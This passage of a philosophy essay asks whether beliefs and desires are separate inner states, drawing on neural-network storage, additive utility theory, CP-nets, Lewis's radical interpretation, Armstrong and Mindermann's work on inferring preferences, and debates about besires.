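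The same arithmetic helps to explain why the network accepted "Cats have legs". The code for that statement is the code for "Dogs have legs" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Dogs have fur". The hidden units' input for the new statement therefore depends entirely on their inputs for three training statements.

"Fish have eggs" is the only one of the seventeen statements that uses the ninth and tenth input units. For all the others, these two units are at 0, so their weights have no effect. Someone could therefore teach Network A that fish have eggs by changing only the four weights from the ninth unit, and the sixteen original scores would stay the same. For example, she could choose the four weights so that "eggs" has the same effect on the hidden units as "scales". The network would then accept "Fish have eggs", as it accepts "Fish have scales", and reject "Dogs have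 eggs", as it rejects "Dogs have scales". She could erase the new knowledge by restoring the four old weights.

So Network A could gain and lose just the extra belief in Ramsey and colleagues' own example. They missed this because they trained Network B separately instead of adding the statement to Network A. If Network B's training began from different random weights, as is usual, it would probably have differed from Network A almost everywhere even if it had learned the same sixteen statements. The comparison shows that two networks can store the same information in different ways, but not what happens when one network learns one more thing.

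The two-weight memory also weakens their argument about generalisation. Infinitely many pairs of weights give the answer 3 for Alder when the key is (1, 1), including (2, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3). These are exactly the pairs that add up to 3, although they look like a jumble when listed. Lewis's two calculators similarly shared a description. Networks A and B may not share one this simple, since their hidden units can split the computation differently, but if they do, a list of their weights would not show it.

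Gershman and colleagues describe a theorem of Irie and others about a single layer of weights with no hidden units. If we train such a layer by repeatedly reducing its errors, its final weights equal its starting weights plus one term for each training step. In that sense, the layer never loses anything it has learned, though later terms may mask earlier ones. This may seem to settle whether a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces.

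However, each of these terms is a correction, not a belief. Its size depends on the layer's error at that moment, which depends on everything the layer had learned before. The layer may also need many corrections for one statement, and subtracting them all would not usually give the weights it would have had if it had never been trained on that statement.

### Place and independence

A network can spread each item over all its weights and still let us change one item alone. It can also store items in separate places, yet deleting one changes how much the others contribute. Abdulla and colleagues describe memories, called modern Hopfield networks, that may keep every item in a slot of its own. The output is a weighted average of all the items, with more weight on those whose keys match the question better. The weights in this average always add up to 1. If a memory holds two items that match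 equally well and their answers are 3 and 1, the output is 2. If someone deletes the second item, the first gets all the weight and the output becomes 3.

Whether beliefs are separate inner states depends on their independence, not their location. The stories about Henry, Alice and Clouseau require that one belief or desire can come, go or be at work without another, but not that each has its own piece of the brain. Lewis's tearing test checks only location, so a carrier can fail it and still have separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues asked about independence, but the evidence they took from their networks was mostly about location. Their argument would succeed against a mind whose beliefs nobody could change or use one at a time, but distributed storage alone doesn't make a mind like that.

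How independent a person's beliefs are would then depend largely on how much their keys overlap. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that language models, which also use distributed storage, forget old facts more when the new facts they learn have similar keys. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) argues that any system that stores facts on top of one another will tend to blend those with similar keys. Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain stores keys in one region, the medial temporal lobe, and contents in another, the neocortex. This would let it use keys that are easy to tell apart, even for similar contents.

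If the brain doesn't fully succeed in this, some beliefs will be more separate than others. Losing the belief that his car keys are in the refrigerator might affect what Henry believes about his house keys but not what he believes about Jupiter.

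## Whether the desire state divides into desires

Desires raise the same question of independence as beliefs, but people also have to weigh their desires against one another, because they can rarely satisfy them all. On one picture, a person has separate desires, each with its own strength, and she weighs an option by adding up the strengths of the desires it would satisfy. On a rival picture, she has a single ranking of whole ways the world might be, and we describe features of that ranking when we talk about her particular desires. Alice's two motives for going to the office fit either picture, because an undivided desire state could give the conversation and the e-mail values that happen to add up.

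### Adding up or ranking wholes

The possible-worlds model assigns utilities to complete possibilities, each of which settles what is for dinner, who is there and everything else. Only comparisons between the utilities matter, so doubling them all or adding 3 to each would not change the wants they represent.

Bacchus and Grove, in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, point out that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of features we use to describe them, and that each possibility might need its own utility. If a dinner has ten features that may each be present or absent, there are 1,024 possible dinners. Someone with a separate desire about each feature would need only ten numbers. She can manage with so few if her utility is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

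u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Suppose x₁ is the dessert and x₂ is the music. If cake is worth 3 units more to her than fruit, that difference stays the same whatever music is playing. She could stop caring about cake and still care about the music as much as before.

### Red with meat, white with fish

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of someone who prefers red wine if there is meat for dinner and white wine if there is fish, all else being equal. Suppose her utilities are as follows:

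| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 4 | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | 3 |

If she had separate desires about food and wine, each number would be the sum of a value for the food, f, and a value for the wine, w. Her preferences would then require that

f(meat) + w(red) > f(meat) + w(white)

f(fish) + w(white) > f(fish) + w(red)

The value of the food cancels in each line, so red would have to be worth more than white and white more than red, which is impossible. Changing the numbers in the table would not help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of her preferences.

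Features can also interact without any such reversal. Bacchus and Grove describe an agent who gives a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. She always prefers health to illness and wealth to poverty. But wealth adds 3 to her utility if she is healthy and only 1 if she is ill, so no separate values for health and wealth add up to these utilities.

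Separate values for health and wealth, such as 2 and 1, would be enough to put the four outcomes in order. The interaction matters when she gambles. Suppose one gamble gives her an even chance of having both or neither, and another gives each of the four outcomes the same chance. Both gambles give her an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, but the first is worth (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5 to her and the second is worth (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2. So whether her desires look separate depends on whether we consider her attitude to risk.

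### When a ranking splits

Economists have worked out when a ranking has an additive utility. The main requirement is coordinate independence. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be two values of one feature, let a and b be two ways of filling in all the other features, and let ≽ mean "is at least as good as". Then

(xᵢ, a) ≽ (xᵢ, b) if and only if (yᵢ, a) ≽ (yᵢ, b)

In other words, if two options share a feature, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that feature is. Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares about rent, size and distance from work. If both flats are near work, she prefers a small, cheap one to a large, expensive one. If both are far from work, she prefers the large one, because she would often work at home. Her preferences violate the condition, even though she always prefers a lower rent, more space and a shorter journey when nothing else differs.

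Gerard Debreu proved the classic theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1959). Root and Sadler (2026) use a later version by Peter Wakker in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*. If at least three features matter, each feature varies without gaps, and preferences do not jump, a ranking that satisfies coordinate independence has an additive utility. If only two features matter, the ranking must meet a further condition. The values v₁, v₂ and so on are then fixed, apart from the unit of measurement and the starting point of each scale, so the ranking determines how much more the person cares about ten minutes' travel than about ten square metres.

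The theorem doesn't cover the dinner, because the dinner has only two features and neither varies continuously. But every additive utility satisfies coordinate independence, so no additive utility can represent preferences that violate it. The wine drinker's preferences violate even a much weaker condition, which forbids only reversals of strict preference. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) calls this condition weak separability.

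A ranking concerns the content of a desire state, however, and the carrier may have parts even when the ranking does not split. *CP-nets* sets out a way to store preferences as conditional rules. In one example, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. She prefers fish soup to vegetable soup if the main course is meat, and the reverse if it is fish. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These five rules compare dinners that differ in one respect, and by chaining the comparisons together we can rank almost all of the eight possible dinners. Of the 28 pairs, the rules leave only one undecided. (Both dinners in that pair have vegetable soup, but one has meat with white wine and the other has fish with red.)

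This diner could forget the rule about wine with fish soup and keep the other four. The inner state that carries her wants therefore has separable parts, even though no additive utility function represents her ranking. Someone whose ranking is perfectly additive might store it in a network that spreads each value over many weights. Additivity is therefore evidence about what a person's wants are like, and only indirectly about what carries them.

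### Organic wholes

G. E. Moore (1903) raised a similar question about goodness. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he warns against assuming that a whole is worth exactly the sum of what its parts are worth. For example, being conscious of a beautiful object is very good, but the object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and consciousness is also part of many experiences that are worth very little. Moore calls such wholes organic. Many philosophers have accepted the principle, though *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

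Moore insists that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. The extra value belongs to the whole, just as two stones together are two although neither stone is two. Holists about reasons, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think instead that a consideration can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. On their view, the fact that the wine is red gives the diner a reason to choose it with meat and a reason not to choose it with fish.

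A defender of separate desires can reply that we have described the diner's desires too coarsely. Atheist Ethicist's *British Ethical Theorists 0014 Values* (2019), a blog post about Thomas Hurka's history of British ethics, translates Moore's principle into a claim about desire. If having both P and Q is worth more or less to someone than the sum of their separate values, she must have a third desire that explains the difference. The diner's third desire could be that the wine suit the food. If meat is worth 2 units, fish 1, either wine in itself 0, and a suitable wine 2, the totals match those in the table. The diner has no desire for red wine as such, so none of her desires reverses.

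The reply succeeds here, but only by making the object of desire larger. Whether the wine suits the food depends on both, so she has to consider them together to tell whether she has what she wants. The same method works for any utilities. With ten features, we can always reproduce the 1,024 utilities from a constant and 1,023 terms, one for each feature and each combination of features. A person whose desires needed all of these terms would in effect have a ranking of whole dinners, and calling the terms "desires" would not make her wants any more separate.

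The reply is more convincing when it needs only a few terms, as it does for the wine. It also shows that whether utility is additive depends on which features we choose. "The wine is red" and "the wine suits the food" are each true of two of the four dinners. If we describe each dinner by its food and by whether the wine suits it, her utility is additive.

Many desires may fall between single features and whole worlds. Bacchus and Grove study utilities that split into overlapping clusters, as when the diner also cares which vegetables go with the meat or fish:

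u = f(wine, dish) + g(dish, vegetables)

The wine and the vegetables don't interact once we know the dish, but the dish appears in both f and g. We could move 2 units for meat from f to g without changing any total. So her utilities don't determine how much of the value of a meat dinner belongs to each cluster. This makes it difficult to count desires, because two overlapping clusters may be real and yet have no definite strengths of their own.

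### Wanting something for its properties

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis remarks that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. We would want to know what the person liked about it. In *Decision theory and folk psychology* (1991), Philip Pettit makes a similar point about desire in general, arguing that people want prospects because of the properties those prospects have. According to Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Pettit regards it as a platitude that our attitudes to the properties of detailed outcomes fully explain our attitudes to the outcomes themselves.

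Thoma accepts that particular desires explain at least part of people's choices. She imagines that her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. He explains her choices by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. These wants have simple objects. To describe her choices by one consistent ranking, he would need to rank much more detailed outcomes, which might include the drink's caffeine content, whether she has a meeting, and whether the milk is running low. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to outcomes like these. Someone who weighs up several wants may choose without forming a further attitude to the whole outcome.

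This is a good argument against storing a ranking one world at a time. Nobody has compared all 523,776 pairs of 1,024 dinners. But a desire state might be able to produce comparisons its owner has never made, just as someone can have a map without having considered every distance on it. Thoma's argument makes it likely that people produce these comparisons from something smaller than whole outcomes, but it doesn't follow that the values of the smaller things can be added together. The wine drinker also chooses dinners for their properties, including the wine's colour, but how much she values that colour depends on the food.

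Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, show how this could work. An agent has a set of motivating reasons, which are the properties that affect her preferences, and a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of them. She prefers one option to another if the combination of motivating reasons true of it ranks higher. The theory allows for holism about reasons, because the weighing relation can rank red wine above white with meat but white above red with fish. If the colour of the wine then stops motivating her, only the food affects her preferences, and she becomes indifferent between the two wines.

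On this theory, a person can lose one reason without losing the others, even though the value she places on a combination of things isn't the sum of the values she places on each. But the weighing relation ranks whole combinations, including ones that don't currently matter to her, and the theory doesn't require that relation to divide into parts. A mind that worked like this would have a list of things it cared about and one undivided way of weighing them.

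### Wanting in one respect and wanting overall

On the morning of her meeting, Thoma wants coffee in one respect, for its taste, but wants tea overall. Daniel Hausman, whose view she discusses, defines preference as an attitude that compares things by taking everything relevant into account. A ranking of whole possibilities directly represents what someone wants overall, so it may seem to leave out desires that are outweighed, such as Thoma's desire for coffee.

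A preference ranking can still reflect particular desires if we compare possibilities that differ in only one respect. If two drinks were equally calming, Thoma would presumably prefer one that tasted of coffee to one that tasted of tea. Her ranking therefore reflects her liking for the taste of coffee even on a day when she drinks tea. The wine drinker is harder to describe in this way. Other things being equal, she prefers red in some cases and white in others, so there is no general answer to whether she wants red wine.

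If there were a steak in front of her, we would still say in conversation that she wants red wine. Phillips-Brown argues in *Desiderative Lockeanism* that decision theory can specify when it is true to say that someone wants something, and that these conditions vary with the context in two ways. If he is right, many such reports could be true of one undivided desire state.

Some wants may not be settled until a person asks herself what she wants. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* treats the question "What do I want to do?" as a question about which of one's desires is strongest, and argues that giving an answer sometimes helps make it true. This is awkward for both pictures of wanting, because neither the strengths of stored desires nor the ranking of whole worlds would be fully fixed before she answered.

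### Plans, landscapes and networks

A map can show how someone wants things to be as well as how she thinks they are. Camp's example is a map of the estate that a lottery winner would build, and builders would change the land to match it. But the map shows only one arrangement, so if there were no room for both the pond and the tower, it wouldn't show which to leave out. A total desire state has to rank the alternatives, since people seldom get exactly what they want. The owner could draw a separate plan for each possibility and give each a utility, but the number of plans would grow as quickly as the number of maps did for Rescorla's robots.

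A contour map of value would represent trade-offs better. Suppose distance east stands for the amount of sugar in a cup of coffee, distance north for the amount of milk, and height for how much someone wants the result. If her utility is additive, every slice from west to east has the same shape, though some slices are higher than others. If she likes more sugar when there is more milk, the high ground forms a diagonal ridge, and the slices differ in shape. Flattening the map from west to east to remove her taste for sugar would then also require deciding what to do about the ridge. However, the map can show only two features, so it is a poor model of everything a person wants.

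Distributed storage is a better model for desire than maps are. The simplest network, with one weight for each feature and no hidden units, adds up its weighted inputs, so it stores desires separately. Changing one weight leaves the others as they were. But this network can't represent a preference for red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Suppose one input is 1 for meat and −1 for fish, and another is 1 for red and −1 for white. The weight for wine would have to be positive to favour red with meat and negative to favour white with fish.

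The network needs another unit for the combination of food and wine, with an activation of 1 if the wine suits the food and −1 if it doesn't. With weights of 0.5 for the food, 0 for the wine's colour and 1 for the combination, plus a bias of 2.5, the outputs are exactly the utilities in the table. In this small network, her desire for a suitable wine has its own unit and its own weight. In a larger one, the desire might be spread across many units, and whether it was separate would depend, as with beliefs, on whether it could change independently.

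### Losing one desire

The diner's utilities at one time don't determine what would happen if she lost a desire. Suppose she has a single desire that the wine should suit the food, worth 2 units, and loses it. Her utility is then 2 for meat with either wine and 1 for fish with either wine, so she still prefers meat.

But she might instead have had one desire for red wine with meat and another for white wine with fish, each worth 2 units. If she loses only her desire for red with meat, her utility for that dinner falls from 4 to 2, while fish with white wine stays at 3, so she now prefers fish. Both descriptions fit the original table but give different predictions about what she will order. Evans's standard for real parts, whether a person can gain or lose them independently, applies here too. If a bad cold made her indifferent between wines with both dishes at once, that would be some evidence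 for a single desire. If she stopped wanting red with meat but still wanted white with fish, she would seem to have had two.

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a desire is just a disposition to act. On this theory, it is less clear what would show that the desire state divides into separate desires. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to get herself some. One undivided state might give her this disposition and many others, and she could lose her disposition to get tea through a change that also altered what she would do about coffee. To lose only her desire for tea, she would have to keep her other dispositions, or at least those that did not depend on wanting tea.

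A person can even lose a desire, in the everyday sense, because her beliefs change while her utilities stay the same. Dietrich and List give the example of someone who goes to a café because she craves coffee and it is available there. If she hears that the café has run out, she will probably stop wanting to go, though she wants coffee as much as before.

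## Whether belief can be told apart from desire

A customer who hears that the café has run out of coffee will stay at home, just as she would if she had lost her taste for coffee. Someone who saw only that she stayed at home could not tell whether her beliefs or her desires had changed, but he could find out by offering her a cup. In other cases, no further choice the person made would show which had changed.

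### Two readings of the same bets

Omar is indifferent between two tickets. One pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays £10 if it stays dry. Perhaps he thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values money equally in both. But he might think that rain is 80 per cent likely and value money four times as much if it stays dry, because he plans to spend it at an outdoor fair. If a pound in wet weather is worth 1 unit to him, the rain ticket is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units and the dry ticket 0.2 × 4 × 10 = 8 units.

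No other bet on the weather would show which reading is right. If a bet pays x pounds in the wet and y pounds in the dry, its value to Omar is

Fifty-fifty reading: 0.5x + 0.5y

80 per cent reading: 0.8x + (0.2 × 4)y = 0.8x + 0.8y

The value on the 80 per cent reading is always 1.6 times the value on the fifty-fifty reading, so both readings rank all bets in the same order. Omar would make the same choices even if he were 99 per cent sure of rain, as long as money was worth 99 times as much to him when it was dry, because his choices depend only on probability multiplied by value.

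Watching how he reacts to evidence doesn't show which reading is right. Suppose his barometer falls, and it is three times as likely to fall before rain as before dry weather. On the fifty-fifty reading, his odds on rain go from 1:1 to 3:1. On the 80 per cent reading, they go from 4:1 to 12:1, but money still matters to him four times as much if it stays dry. On both readings, £1 if it rains is now worth as much to him as £3 if it doesn't, so he makes the same choices.

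If we ask someone how likely he thinks rain is, his answer is also an action, and we can learn from it only if we assume that he wants to tell us the truth and that we know what his words mean.

There may still be a fact about which reading is right. Omar's brain might keep a record of how often it rains, in which case he would have a definite belief about rain, but his choices would be poor evidence of it. Or his brain might store only a combined value for each ticket. Those values would be enough to produce all his bets, but no part of them would be his belief about rain as opposed to his desire for money.

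### What the representation theorems secure

Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, some assignment of probabilities and utilities represents them. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 yields a single set of probabilities, but it assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world, so £10 must be worth the same in the rain as in the sun. Under that assumption, only the fifty-fifty reading of Omar is possible. But his bets would meet Savage's conditions even if the 80 per cent reading were true, and the theorem would then give him the wrong probability.

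We could try to repair this by describing the outcomes more fully, such as "£10 to spend at the fair". But Savage also requires preferences about "constant acts", which produce the same outcome whatever the world is like, and nobody can spend £10 at the fair if rain has closed it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that many constant acts are impossible, even according to the person's own beliefs. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough, but even two are too many for someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, because she would need preferences about an act with the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

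Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, does without constant acts. A person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The drawback is that her ranking no longer fixes the probabilities. If the probabilities P and desirabilities D represent it, so do any P\* and D\* of the form

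P\*(X) = P(X) × (cD(X) + d)

D\*(X) = (aD(X) + b) ÷ (cD(X) + d)

Here ad − bc must be positive, cD(X) + d must be positive for every proposition that has some probability, and it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain. Unless c is 0, some of the probabilities will usually change. For example, with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/6 and d = 1:

| Tomorrow's weather | P | D | P\* | D\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
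| Rain | 0.3 | −2 | 0.2 | −3 |
| Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sun | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |

Someone with the probabilities P thinks rain is likelier than sun, and someone with P\* thinks the opposite. Yet they would welcome the same news in the same order. "It won't rain", for instance, has a desirability of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86, for one of them and 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 for the other, so both rank it between cloud and sun. (With so few propositions, many other numbers would fit too. Bolker's theorem applies to a much richer set, in which any proposition with some probability can be divided further, and there this transformation is the only freedom left.)

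In the table, the probability of cloud doesn't change, because she neither welcomes nor regrets it. Which of rain and sun is more likely can change, because she feels differently about them. Her ranking leaves open only the probabilities of things she cares about. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. They argue that her preferences don't settle which of these she thinks is more likely. By the formula, that is true only if she cares where it snows. If the two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the more likely one stays more likely.

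If desirability had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0 and the probabilities would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are unlimited, and it would be odd if nobody could have definite beliefs without unlimited desires. They discuss two other remedies. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions a person is more confident of, but then we no longer derive her beliefs from her preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". Someone may well prefer one of these to the other, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal that preference.

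The theorems therefore show when we can describe a person by a pair of functions, and how much freedom we have in choosing the pair. They don't show that she has two inner states, one for each function.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what each part of him would do in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses this scenario to ask how physical facts determine mental ones, not to propose a practical method.

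Two of Lewis's six principles do the most to determine what Karl believes and desires. According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good thing to do. According to the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis supposes that Karl and the interpreter learn from experience in the same way, so their beliefs differ mainly because their evidence does. He supposes they also share basic values, which lead to different desires when combined with different beliefs. All this holds only approximately, since Karl may have learned to like things the interpreter doesn't, such as raw eel.

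Charity could help us choose between the readings of Omar. We would ask what it is reasonable for someone with his history to think and want, which we can't learn from his bets. If he has always lived where it rains on half of all days, and he has seen no forecast, he has no reason to think rain is 80 per cent likely. But if it rains there on four days out of five, and he has been looking forward to the fair for weeks, the 80 per cent reading makes better sense of him.

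Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy all the principles perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and gave no argument that the missing constraints exist. He did accept that some cases are indeterminate because no interpretation fits well, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

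In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concludes that he was wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compares people to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having a certain number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. A defective 58C in that state has the same number in the register, even if the state has unusual effects in it. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that works as a desire for fame in most people. The interpreter therefore needs a scheme that covers everyone of Karl's kind, in possible situations as well as actual ones. If several schemes tie but disagree about Karl, Lewis suggests that we could ascribe to him either what they all agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns.

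By the time of *Reduction of Mind*, the interpreter has to make sense of the behaviour that an inner state tends to cause, even if it never causes that behaviour in Karl. Elliott adds that we must consider how the state would change in response to new evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns because he is disposed to run at the sight of red noses and silly shoes, even if he never sees any. This is an improvement, but it doesn't settle Omar's case, since he would react to the barometer in the same way on both readings. Lewis expected facts about causes and effects to leave a great deal open, and he relied on limits to what is reasonable to settle the rest.

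Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that Lewis needs a representation theorem, because the interpreter can at best read Karl's preferences off the physical facts and must derive everything else from those. The known theorems either don't settle what he believes, set conditions that no real person could meet, or require information about his mind that the physical facts don't directly supply. Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on preferences alone. He also denies that we can identify Karl's preferences with what he would choose if he had other options, because having those options might change what he believes. For example, a man who could choose between rain and sun tomorrow would presumably believe that he could control the weather, and that belief might change what he wanted too.

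Elliott seems right about what Lewis thought. But Lewis only sketched the limits on what is reasonable to believe and want. Until someone states them fully, nobody can know whether they leave one interpretation of Karl or many.

### Must believers be rational?

Lewis's approach implies that nobody could have beliefs and desires without being at least somewhat rational. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, call this the Rationality Constraint. On their reconstruction of his argument, folk psychology defines belief by its causal role, and only someone who is minimally rational could have states that fill that role. So believers are minimally rational by definition.

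Smithies and colleagues don't think that people's errors in reasoning experiments refute Lewis, who required only a modicum of rationality. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards marked A, B, 1 and 2, and have to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. Most realise that they must turn over the A, but few turn over the 2, which would break the rule if it had an A on the back. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But even pessimistic psychologists agree that people often reason well.

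Smithies and colleagues' own objection is that irrationality comes in degrees, and we can conceive of cases far more extreme than any real one. Lewis had allowed for a madman whose states have bizarre causes and effects, since we can classify those states by what they do in other people. Smithies and colleagues ask us to conceive of a whole community of such madmen. If the madmen would still have beliefs, a state's causal role can't be what makes it a belief. Smithies and colleagues conclude that we understand belief partly through experiencing our own beliefs as feelings of conviction.

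If Smithies and colleagues are right, people can tell belief from desire without relying on conduct. Omar could notice that he feels sure it will rain, even though his bets leave this open. But most beliefs come with no feeling most of the time. Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous even while he is thinking about lunch. They could say that Harry would feel conviction if the subject came up, but then his standing belief is a disposition again, and people in a sufficiently mad community might lack this disposition too. It is also unclear whether such a community is conceivable. We can easily imagine people who behave chaotically, but it is harder to say what we add when we imagine that one of their states is a belief that it is raining rather than a wish for rain.

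McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, gives another argument against Davidson's principle of charity. If having beliefs guaranteed that most of them were true, nobody could seriously wonder whether the external world is as it seems, but people do. Lewis's version of the principle avoids this problem because it requires beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence, not true. The victim of a perfect illusion would have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false.

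According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, in some cases anything Karl did would trivially confirm both of Lewis's principles, so they would add nothing to the physical description of him. This is a serious worry about Rationalization on its own, because any behaviour would make sense given some combination of beliefs and desires. Charity is meant to exclude most of these combinations.

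### Odd desires or bad planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann 2017) shows how much more freedom an interpreter has if the person may also be irrational. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not David Armstrong, Lewis's ally.) The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them. A person's "policy" is what she would do in each situation, and her "reward function" measures how good each action is by her own standards. A "planner" is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all her biases and mistakes.

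Even an observer who knew an agent's whole policy could not work out its reward function, because any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner. Suppose Nora takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. She may want to stay dry and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to get wet and reliably choose the worst way to get what she wants. Or she may want nothing and have a planner that makes her take the umbrella anyway.

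When theories fit the same data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and they prove that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so "wants to get wet and plans perversely" is about as simple as "wants to stay dry and plans well". They also argue, less conclusively, that the true description of a person is more complex than the silly ones, which require little more than a record of what she does. The true description would have to include the details of her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

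Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. Since people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions. In one project that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, researchers start by assuming that people are rational apart from random errors, then adjust their model of the planner to fit the systematic errors they find.

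On Lewis's theory, as Elliott presents it, part of what makes a state a desire to stay dry is that, in people like Nora, it tends to make them keep dry when they can. This suggests that someone who says they all want to get wet and always plan perversely is misusing the word "want". Lewis's interpreter can also look inside Nora's head, while the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof sees only her policy. If her brain compares the results of different actions before she acts, we can reject the suggestion that her planner ignores what she wants. Looking inside is less help with the reversed description, because a number in the brain that we call a reward could just as well be a penalty that the brain tries to keep high, so to reject that description we need the point about what "want" means.

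Neither answer settles more ordinary cases. If a student keeps putting off her thesis, she may want to finish it but be bad at resisting distractions, or she may not want to finish it very much. Both descriptions make sense, and both may fit everything she does. To choose between them, we would need to know more about how she makes her choices than that some planner and some set of wants produce them.

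### States that are said to be both

Ruth Millikan argues that some representations describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a honeybee dances in the hive, the angle and length of its dance correspond to where the nectar is and guide other bees there. The dance has no separate descriptive part that the bees could combine with a different goal, such as avoiding the place. Millikan considers states that only describe or only direct more sophisticated, because an animal that has them also needs a way to combine them.

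One test of whether a creature has beliefs distinct from its desires is whether it can use the same information for different ends. Tolman's rats seem to pass, since they learned their way round a maze without reward and later used that knowledge to reach food. But the separation may be incomplete, since the pattern of activity in a rat's hippocampus also shifts when its goals change.

J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for a mental state that is both a belief and a desire. Philosophers usually discuss besires in connection with moral judgement. Suppose Maya judges that it would be good to visit her sick uncle. She seems to believe that the visit would be good and also to want to go, and some philosophers think that this belief and this desire are a single state.

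Followers of David Hume reply that belief and desire can always be separated. If Maya becomes depressed, she may still be just as sure that a visit would be good but feel no inclination to go. If a single state, a "besire", had been both her belief and her desire, she could not have lost only the desire. Defenders of besires can answer that depression replaced her besire with an ordinary belief that she would express in the same words. The example doesn't settle which happened, because in both cases Maya would agree that she should go and then stay home.

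Michael Smith argues more generally that someone who sees that P is false tends to lose her belief that P but not her desire that P, and a single state could not both disappear and remain. This argument works if the belief and the desire have the same content, but Maya's have different contents. She believes that a visit would be good, and she wants to visit. Seeing that she is still at home gives her no reason to stop believing that a visit would be good.

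Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) that a belief and a desire can differ in strength even when their contents are related in this way. Suppose the strength of Maya's desire to visit always equals her confidence that a visit would be good. She assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that she will visit and 0.5 to the claim that a visit would be good, and treats the two as independent. Then she learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false, which had a probability of 0.25. Her confidence that a visit would be good rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67. But in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of visiting is an average over the possibilities in which she visits. She has ruled out none of those, and their relative probabilities haven't changed, so her desire stays at 0.5.

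The proof assumes that learning something doesn't change how much Maya values each complete possibility. Defenders of besires may reject this, since they think learning what is good can change what a person wants. But they then need to explain how her values should change in a case like this one, where she has learned nothing about what a visit would be like.

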